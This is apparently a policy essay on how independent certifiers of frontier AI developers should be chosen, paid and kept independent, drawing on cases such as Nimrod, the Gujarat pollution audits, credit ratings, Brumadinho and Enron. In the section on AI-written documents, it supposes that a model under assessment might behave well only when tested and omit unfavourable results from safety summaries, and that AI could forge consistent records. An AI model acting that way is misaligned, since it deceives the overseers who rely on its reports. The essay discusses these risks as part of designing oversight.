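The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced similar planning rules for seafood, but could inspect each processor only about once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line due for inspection was not running, so the inspector could review only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

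The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan. They lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in two large district offices estimated that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years. A frontier AI model might be several generations out of date by then.

According to the National Academies, staff at Britain's offshore regulator review each safety case before work begins, then visit the platform and spend days talking to workers and watching them work. This takes a large expert staff. Britain and Norway together oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities, while the American regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000. Because there are so few frontier developers, the United States could follow the British approach for AI if it could hire the experts.

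### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case that should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. The engineers had considered a fire in that part of the aircraft and rated it improbable. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

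The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had agreed to the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. BAE had not hired QinetiQ, so the usual worry about a firm paying its own certifier does not explain this failure. A certifier that is independent of the developer can still be careless, and a client that wants the work finished may not object.

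The Nimrod disaster shows that people can overlook a danger in a long safety file even when nobody means to deceive anyone. A reader might have asked about a fire near the duct if BAE's engineers had never discussed it, but they had assessed it and given it a reassuring rating, so the question looked settled. One disaster is not enough to estimate how often safety cases fail, especially since there is no public inquiry when a safety case prevents a crash.

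### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures. Some of these worked and others were mostly symbolic, but over time judges came to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, so employers helped define what counted as obeying the law. A 2011 study by Edelman and four colleagues of about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges' deference to these policies and procedures had grown.

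The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine what people care about, such as the quality of a hospital's care, so they examine the hospital's system for checking its own quality. The hospital then works on having a system that auditors can inspect, and the audit reassures the public even though no one has looked closely at the care patients receive.

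Edelman's evidence is about judges and Power's book is more interpretation than measurement, so neither shows how often certifiers would make the same mistake. But a certifier who does not know how to judge an AI model's behaviour may be tempted to check only that the developer has a safety committee, a risk register and a named officer for each hazard.

### Developers' adherence to their own frameworks

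AI developers have an advantage the meat plants lacked, because they were writing their own frameworks before any law required them and can largely decide what the frameworks promise. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how four developers behaved in 2025 and early 2026. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and the companies dispute some of her conclusions.

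In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model lied 49 percent of the time.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity. Critics said that the company's framework required safeguards at this rating against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way of measuring. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity, but nobody had the authority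 to settle the dispute before release.

Google had promised to run new evaluations after any material increase in a model's performance. That same month, it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had also run additional ones. Dated records would have quickly shown which evaluations Google had run before the launch.

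In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this kind of pressure for a firm that must act on whatever it finds.

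Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance. Firms have a reason to commit to less when the law penalizes them for breaking their commitments.

A developer may have good reasons to revise a framework, since a threshold that made sense a year ago may be wrong today. The certifier could still judge each release by the version in force when testing began, and require a written reason for every later change. Somebody other than the developer also has to decide whether the framework's promises are adequate. Gallagher points to accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit under federal oversight, writes the rules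 that companies follow in their accounts.

xAI's was the easiest breach to spot, because it had published a number. The OpenAI dispute continued because people could argue over what the words meant. This counts against the idea that documents are always harder to game than explicit rules, since an explicit rule inside a document made the document easier to enforce.

### Records made at the time of each decision

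Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but objected that it lacks contemporaneous records and truly independent verification, so oversight would begin too late. A record made on the day of a decision is valuable because its author does not yet know the outcome, whereas after an accident everyone involved has a reason to remember having been careful.

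For a model release, such a record might list the people who made the decision, the test results they had seen, the version of the framework they applied and any objections from staff. The developer could send the certifier a digital fingerprint of the file on the same day. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it would change if even one word did. The developer could keep the file confidential and still prove later that nobody had altered it, although the fingerprint would not prove that the record was true or complete.

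Staff who know that a prosecutor may read their meeting minutes could also hold their candid discussions by phone. Environmental regulators faced a similar problem with companies' internal audits, and assured companies that they would generally not use those audits against them. A similar assurance for AI developers might cover honest doubts about a model, but not false records or a failure to act on a known danger.

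Certifiers can fill some gaps in the records by interviewing people. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a review in which an outsider interviews everyone from a system's designers to the people it affects, examines the data, models and test results, and rates both the process and the outcome. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing, and report early evidence that it finds problems particular to each system. Neither system was a frontier model, and the researchers were testing their own method. But in the Nimrod case, a few interview questions would probably have revealed that the adviser had not read the reports.

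### When AI systems write the documents

AI systems can do much of the paperwork described so far. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect them to run safety tests, compile and file transparency reports, update company procedures to meet new legal requirements, and even correspond with regulators. This "automated compliance" would lower the cost of regulation, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that Congress could write laws that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Startups would benefit most because they have fewer people to spare for paperwork.

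Documents that are easy to produce are also weaker evidence of a firm's effort. Coglianese and Lazer thought that for some firms a regulator might need to check only how much effort went into planning, since a firm that hires experts and studies its hazards will probably improve. A long, careful hazard analysis used to show that somebody had spent months on it, but an AI system can now produce one that looks just as careful in an afternoon.

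Consistency between records is weaker evidence for the same reason. An AI system could generate a year of minutes, emails and test summaries that all agree with one another, with few people knowing about it. If only two employees know of the forgery, and each has the same 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure falls to 19 percent. The certifier would have to give more weight to records that the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's logs or digital fingerprints of documents, deposited with an outside party when the documents were created.

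Another problem arises if the model under assessment, or a closely related model, helps write the safety case. A model that behaves well only when tested might also omit unfavorable results from a summary. The certifier should at least receive the raw logs along with the model's summary of them.

Automation could help the certifier too. A human team that reads 200 of 10,000 decision records at random has a 2 percent chance of picking the one that matters. An AI system can read them all and flag those that conflict with the logs. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best when regulators also automate responsibly. They also suggest that proper use of an automated compliance system could count as evidence that a firm obeyed the law. This calls for caution, because a certifier who accepted the system as proof would, like Edelman's judges, be relying on the existence of a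 procedure.

### Rules or paperwork

No study covered here compares a fixed test with a documentation duty for the same hazard, in AI or elsewhere. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes claims about the merits of different types of regulation as "too often anecdotal". The available evidence partly supports the claim that explicit rules are easier to game than documentation. Documentation makes it harder to lie about what happened, especially when the developer doesn't control all the records, but it does little to stop a developer from making weak promises or arguing that an obvious danger is improbable.

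A developer can game the test for an explicit rule even if the certifier is honest. To game a documentation requirement, it has to get an inadequate file past a reviewer, which is easiest if the reviewer is short of time, lacks expertise or is anxious to keep the client. Documentation requirements therefore make the certifier's independence and competence more important. They also make favouritism harder to prove, because a certifier that accepts a weak safety case can say it made a reasonable judgment.

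Regulators often combine the two approaches. The Department of Agriculture added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules, so a plant with an excellent plan could still fail. An AI regime could likewise include a few tests with fixed limits in a broader review of the developer's safety case. Congress could also have a second certifier judge a sample of the same files without knowing the first certifier's verdict, as the independent rater did in Australian nursing homes. A certifier that regularly approved safety cases that others rejected would need to explain why, particularly if the developers were paying it.

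## Choosing and paying the certifier

Most private certifiers work under a client-pays model, in which the firm being assessed chooses and pays its certifier. Manufacturers hire the laboratories that test their electrical equipment, companies hire their auditors, and bond issuers hire the agencies that rate their bonds. AI developers would also typically select and pay their IVOs under the FRONTIER Act and the similar state proposals, as LawAI points out. The White House accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

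Paying a certifier threatens its independence mainly when the client can also take its business elsewhere. A fee has little influence on a certifier that will receive it whatever the verdict. A drug company, for example, pays the FDA a fee to review a new medicine, but it cannot take the application to a more lenient agency if the review goes badly.

### When it pays to be strict

Suppose a certifier finds a serious fault and has to decide whether to report it. If it does, the client may dismiss it. Call the chance of that *q*, and the future fees it would lose *F*. If it stays quiet, somebody may later expose the false certificate. Call the chance of that *p*, and the resulting loss *L*, which includes penalties, lost business and perhaps a lost licence. A certifier that cares only about money stays strict if

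*pL* > *qF*.

A hypothetical client pays its certifier $20 million a year and would stay for five years unless it dismissed the certifier, so *F*, the fees at stake, is $100 million. If a bad report carries a 50 percent chance of dismissal, strictness costs the certifier $50 million on average. If a lenient certifier has a 10 percent chance of exposure, leniency costs more than strictness only when *L*, the loss from exposure, is above $500 million. A small chance of exposure is a problem because deterring leniency then requires a very large loss. At 5 percent, *L* would have to exceed $1 billion. For AI the chance could be even lower, since catastrophes are too rare to show which certificates were false.

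Many people would report the fault anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. The inequality still matters to them because clients can choose which certifiers to hire. If lenient firms keep their clients and strict ones lose them, lenient firms will gradually take over the market, even if nobody changes their mind about a particular case.

### A handful of very large clients

A certifier with many clients has more to lose from exposure, because it loses all of them if it loses its licence. Suppose it has *n* equal clients, and its only penalty for a false certificate is the loss of their future fees. Then *L* is *nF*, and the condition becomes *n* > *q*/*p*. With a 50 percent chance of dismissal and a 10 percent chance of exposure, strictness is more profitable only if the certifier has more than five clients.

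On these numbers, even an IVO that certified all five or so leading frontier developers would expect to lose only about as much from risking its licence as from offending a client. If three IVOs divided the developers up, each would expect to lose much less from risking its licence than from offending a client. A testing laboratory with 1,000 small clients can much more easily risk offending one. If each client is worth $100,000 over five years, offending one costs the laboratory $50,000 on average, while a 10 percent chance of losing its licence costs an average of $10 million.

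An IVO would have some protection against pressure from its clients. A developer could not easily replace its IVO if no other had room, and a new one would need months to learn the developer's systems. A large firm with business in other industries would also have more to lose than its AI fees. But competition among IVOs, which supporters of regulatory markets want, would make it easier for a developer to find a replacement.

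### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the client-pays model comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and files a report with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court had anticipated conflicts of interest, so auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

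These safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The board considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

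The researchers and the board then tested a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants into the new scheme and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the scheme worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
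- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of readings, by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot without warning. The typical back-check came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned $700 an audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

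Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a mixture of soot and dust. In the back-checks, 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks placed only 19 percent there.

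Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new scheme. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once also reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, where auditors reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particulate limit when only 14 percent were.

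Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new scheme. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten.

### What the experiment cannot separate

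Every plant in the scheme got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the higher flat fee and back-checks. That would have required separate groups of plants for each change and for the main combinations. The researchers do report evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from a randomized comparison.

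They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work. With back-checks but no assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient, since plants could choose them again the next year. And if auditors were assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the work. This seems right, and it means a regulator that adopts only the cheapest measure shouldn't expect the same result.

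The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. More importantly for AI, a back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and expect a similar reading, whereas two honest certifiers may disagree about the same safety case, which makes a false pass harder to prove. The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished plants for bad readings, but the July version of FRONTIER contains no express fine for inadequate safeguards. An AI certifier freed from client pressure would probably write more honest reports, but developers might not respond to them as the plants did.

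### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. For decades investors paid for the ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Around 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and its main rival, Standard and Poor's (S&P), did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For a few years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for corporate bond ratings.

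*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P rated the bonds lower on average. Once issuers paid S&P too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the bond was weaker.

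Using Moody's as the benchmark answers the objection that the economy may have changed in 1974, since a recession or recovery would have affected both agencies. It does not show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh before the switch, perhaps because investors mind a missed default more than a missed bargain. But correcting that harshness should have raised ratings on all kinds of bonds, and it is hard to explain without the fees why the increase was concentrated in bonds with more money at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite similar, more recent evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

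In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how Fitch's growth affected ratings by Moody's and S&P, which had long dominated the market. Fitch's market share grew from the mid-1990s, faster in some industries than in others. Where it grew faster, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Issuers paid all three agencies for their ratings, so an issuer unhappy with one agency's rating now had another agency it could hire.

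Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the pattern and attributed it to differences between the industries where Fitch grew and those where it did not, so the effect of Fitch's entry remains in dispute. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) examined Egan-Jones, an entrant that charged investors rather than issuers. After Egan-Jones started to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more informative. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P, but because issuers did not pay it, they could not turn to it for a more lenient rating.

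### Vehicle-emissions testers in New York

Car owners in New York State take their vehicles to private garages for a yearly emissions test. The state limits what garages may charge, so they can't compete much on price. But a garage can attract customers by illegally passing cars that should fail, which saves the owners the cost of repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to attract their first customers.

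The researchers could not assign competitors to garages at random, and districts with many garages may differ in other ways. But the large dataset and the link between failing a car and losing its owner as a customer are strong evidence that customers' freedom to leave was part of the cause. In the inequality, each additional nearby garage raised *q*.

For AI, this casts doubt on the "competitive marketplace" of verifiers that Fathom hopes the FRONTIER Act will create. Competition can improve testing methods, as Hadfield expects, but only if whoever chooses the certifier wants better tests. A developer that wants to release its model on time may prefer a certifier that finds fewer problems. Certifiers could compete just as hard for a public body's approval.

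### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and released a wave of mud that killed 270 people. The mining company Vale owned the dam, which held back tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore. Four months earlier, the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

The technical question was whether the tailings could liquefy, that is, suddenly lose their strength and flow. Engineers express the margin as a safety factor, the strength of the dam divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the verge of failure. In its 2018 report, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction. Outside experts convened by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Brazilian rules set no minimum for this case, and TÜV SÜD justified a minimum of 1.05.

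Another engineering company, Tractebel, was due to do the dam's regular audit in September 2018. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Tractebel would not declare the dam stable with such a thin margin, and Vale gave the job to TÜV SÜD, which had already certified the dam in June. Investigators recovered an email from May 2018 in which a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would pressure his team and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass.

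A panel of engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that the dam had failed by liquefaction. The panel did not examine who was to blame, and a later study for federal prosecutors gave a different account of what triggered the liquefaction. In January 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with intentional homicide and alleged that the two companies had colluded to hide the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Vale in 2022 of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the next year. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse, and the claims about pressure and collusion remain allegations.

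The replacement of Tractebel would be troubling even if every engineer at TÜV SÜD sincerely believed that 1.05 was enough. A client that can keep looking until somebody agrees can end up with an honest certificate from the most optimistic certifier. Anyone who reads the certificate will see the favourable opinion but not the earlier refusal.

Brumadinho also counts against relying on a certifier's reputation. TÜV SÜD had a global business and a long-standing reputation to protect, so it stood to lose an enormous amount from exposure. But the people who decided whether to sign worked for its Brazilian branch, for which Vale was an important client. If the partner in charge of an account gains from keeping it while the whole firm bears the loss from a scandal, the expected loss may outweigh the gain for the firm but not for the partner.

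### Who chooses and pays under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO. This most naturally means that the developer picks one and signs a contract with it. The section on IVOs has no minimum contract term, no rule on who may end the contract and no duty to tell the government why a developer has changed certifiers. A developer in Vale's position could replace a reluctant IVO with a more agreeable one, provided both had licences.

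The developer could not replace its IVO secretly, because it has to name the IVO in each filing. It also could not suppress a finished report. The weak point comes earlier, while the IVO is still forming its opinion and the developer can see what it is likely to conclude.

The bill sets stricter payment rules for the yearly compliance audit than for the IVO's assessment, which is more important. For the audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The bill sets no such rules for the IVO's pay, even though the IVO has far more room to be lenient. Instead, the bill tells the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest and funding-disclosure rules that ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry, and to license only applicants that have demonstrated that independence.

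Those rules could be strict. The Under Secretary might require fixed terms, cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from one developer, or demand an explanation for each dismissal. A cap would be awkward because an IVO with two equal clients gets half its fees from each. Regulations might not be able to take the choice of IVO away from developers altogether, since the statute has the developer retain the IVO.

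A ban on paying for results would also have limited effect, because a developer could pay the full $20 million this year, whatever the report concluded, and hire another certifier next year. The $100 million of future fees in the inequality, and any consulting work that came with the account, would still depend on keeping the developer happy.

The bill partly provides for back-checks. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but is not required to do so, and may order the developer to obtain the assessment, apparently from an IVO of its choice. In Gujarat, auditors knew in advance that an outsider would repeat one reading in five. If five developers each received two reports a year, the same rate would mean two back-checks a year, which seems affordable.

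Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the newer bills mentions no change in who chooses or pays the IVOs. Trahan released a summary of her revision and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The exact wording will matter, because requiring developers to "retain" a certifier would produce a very different certifier from requiring that they "be assigned" one. The question does not arise under the SAFE AI Act, which uses government evaluators.

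### Random assignment, choice by the regulator and a levy

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the Enron scandal, three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. Rotation is a mild remedy anyway. The Indian state of Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, but an auditor about to leave one plant still had a reason to seem lenient to the next.

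The table uses the inequality to compare several stronger remedies, again with future fees of $100 million. It assumes that a developer with no formal choice of certifier still has a 5 percent chance of getting a strict one removed, for instance by complaining to officials, and that regular back-checks raise the chance of exposure from 10 to 40 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance of dismissal | Chance of exposure | Loss needed to keep the certifier strict |
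|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no back-checks | 50% | 10% | More than $500 million |
| Developer chooses, regular back-checks | 50% | 40% | More than $125 million |
| Someone else chooses, no back-checks | 5% | 10% | More than $50 million |
| Someone else chooses, regular back-checks | 5% | 40% | More than $12.5 million |

An IVO with one client can lose at most $100 million in fees. With these hypothetical numbers, it stays strict only if someone other than the developer chooses the certifier.

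Random assignment from a list of licensed IVOs is the hardest arrangement for a developer to influence. It also protects developers from officials. After the Fable 5 episode, a company out of favour with the White House might reasonably fear that officials would send it the most hostile certifier, and a lottery rules that out. The drawbacks come from the small number of participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a bad match mattered little. With five developers and three IVOs, one weak IVO could easily be assigned one or two of the world's most capable models for several years. Some matches would also be impossible, for example if an IVO lacked the expertise or its staff had just left the developer.

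A regulator could avoid such mismatches by choosing each certifier itself. It could send specialists in biological weapons to a developer whose model was strong in biology, and reassign a certifier that seemed to be getting too close to its client. But the official making the choice would need to understand the differences among IVOs, and developers would lobby that official instead of the certifiers. A sensible compromise is for the regulator to decide which IVOs are competent to assess a given developer and then pick one at random, for a fixed term that only the regulator can end early.

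Developers have fair objections to losing the choice of certifier. They would have to show their most valuable secrets to a company they did not pick, which might also be working for a rival. They could no longer reject an IVO for being slow or overpriced. Letting developers strike one name from the list, with published reasons, would address some of these concerns with little downside, as long as the list had at least three names.

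With a levy, developers would not pay their certifiers directly. The government would collect fees from the developers and pay the certifiers from a common pool at rates set in advance. If each assessment costs $20 million a year, five developers would have to contribute a total of $100 million. For a developer that barely qualifies for the top tier, $20 million is about 0.6 percent of its yearly AI spending. FRONTIER already requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registering them, so the department would have some experience collecting such fees. Congress would also have to let the department spend the money without a new vote each year, or the certifiers would depend on annual appropriations.

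Pooling fees would achieve little by itself. If developers still chose their IVOs, a lenient IVO would attract more developers and so draw more money from the pool. Assigning IVOs without a pool would probably do better, since a developer that has to pay an assigned IVO can't punish it by leaving. But the developer could still dispute invoices or pay late, so the two measures belong together. The fees also have to cover an honest audit. The old price in Gujarat did not, and a pool that Congress kept too small would have the same problem.

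A certifier could also avoid charging developers by relying on donations. Fathom takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations, including the frontier labs. That works for an advocacy group, but a certifier that needed $20 million a year for each developer would have to please its donors instead of the developers, and the donors could stop giving at any time.

LawAI would replace client-paid certifiers with compulsory liability insurance, so that the company judging the risk had its own money at stake.

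### Why credit ratings never got an assignment system

In 2010, Congress nearly adopted a system for assigning credit rating agencies to securities. Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could show a planned deal to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Senators Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, proposed that a board with an investor majority assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The Senate passed their amendment 64 to 35.

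House and Senate negotiators then weakened it. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea for two years and then to set up an assignment system as it judged "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest. In December 2012, the SEC's staff published a report that described the arguments on each side and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. New rules in 2014 required rating agencies to keep their sales staff away from decisions about ratings, but left issuers free to choose the agency.

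Opponents had objected that agencies sure of receiving work might stop trying to improve. They also argued that a board that rewarded accurate agencies would have to measure accuracy, which could take years because most securities rarely default outside a crisis, and that investors might read an assigned rating as a government endorsement when Dodd-Frank was meant to reduce reliance on ratings. These objections were serious, though some came from agencies with a profitable arrangement to protect. The wording of the statute was probably decisive. Congress had made the system optional, so the SEC could avoid a difficult and unpopular task by doing nothing, and by 2013 the anger that had produced 64 votes had faded.

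Some of these objections are weaker for AI. The government would already be licensing the IVOs, so assigning them would add little to any impression that it endorses them. An AI office would make about five assignments every few years, whereas a board for credit ratings would have handled a constant flow of new securities. But accuracy would be even harder to measure than it was for ratings, so any bonus for accuracy would have to depend on back-checks.

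The July version of FRONTIER repeats the step that stopped the reform of ratings. It leaves the IVOs' conflict-of-interest rules to an official and asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on threats to the IVOs' independence and recommend changes. The first report would arrive a year after enactment. By then, developers might already be signing contracts with certifiers they had chosen, and both sides would have a reason to defend the arrangement.

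## Staff ties, consulting work and dependence on access

If Congress assigned a certifier to each developer and paid all the certifiers from a common pool, a developer could still offer its certifier a separate consulting contract, hire the certifier's best people, or share more information with assessors it liked. A team that spent years in the developer's offices might also come to see risks the way the developer's staff do, even if nobody had offered it anything.

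### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron throughout Enron's existence. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing, so its outside audit partly reviewed its own work. Andersen staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen.

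Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. A committee of Enron's board found in 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of these deals, on top of its audit fees. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Enron's aggressive accounting, noted that fees from the company might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In March, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, from the account after Enron complained about his objections to its methods.

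In November 2001 Enron cut $586 million from its reported profits for 1997 to 2000, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice because the firm's staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

It is unclear from the case how much the consulting mattered, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to please Enron. Andersen's partners knew enough to worry, and its own specialist had objected, so the firm did not lack information.

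### The ban on consulting

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, do its internal auditing or act as its management, among other services. It may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, made up of outside directors, approves in advance. The committee also hires the auditor, which managers often did before. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a top finance officer, the firm generally must wait a year before auditing that client again.

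Research gives the consulting ban only modest support. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which bought relatively more consulting from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits, but Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on the measurement method. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that did not. They found no clear link between corrections and fees for financial systems or internal auditing, two of the services Congress had just banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work.

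Past fees may be the wrong measure, because an auditor's incentive to be lenient comes from the work it hopes to sell next. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs of weaker audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at companies that went on to buy much more consulting from their auditors. They did not find this pattern after the Act.

A ban on consulting seems sensible for AI certifiers. A developer that gets a bad report will want help fixing the problem, and its certifier is the obvious firm to ask. But a certifier that designs a monitoring system and later assesses it has a reason to find that it works. The ban does little harm if the developer can hire someone else for the work, although that may be difficult with so few qualified firms.

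### Assessors who hope for a job

Credit rating analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts became more generous before they changed jobs, but only towards the company that was about to hire them. This is quite strong evidence that the prospective job influenced their ratings, because a generally optimistic analyst would have been generous to every company.

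The hope of a job can also make an assessor work harder. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts of complex securities who were later hired by investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar products, perhaps because banks want to hire people who understand risk.

AI developers also have good reason to hire people skilled at finding faults in models. But an evaluator cannot be sure whether a particular developer will see a damning report as a sign of skill or disloyalty. A cooling-off period, such as a one-year wait before assessors may join a developer they have assessed, addresses the specific problem in the study by Cornaggia and her co-authors. But it also makes certifiers less attractive employers, and they already pay less than developers do.

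### Repeat visits and rotation

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied global brands. Private auditors had checked the factories for violations of codes of conduct, which cover matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The auditors reported fewer violations when:

- one of them had audited the factory before;
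- the team had less training or experience;
- the team consisted only of men;
- the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

Nobody repeated these audits to check which violations were real, so a higher count might have meant more false alarms. That is less likely because better-trained teams, which should make fewer mistakes, reported more violations. The researchers also did not assign auditors at random. Still, the finding on repeat visits is worrying for any plan that keeps the same people inside an AI company for years.

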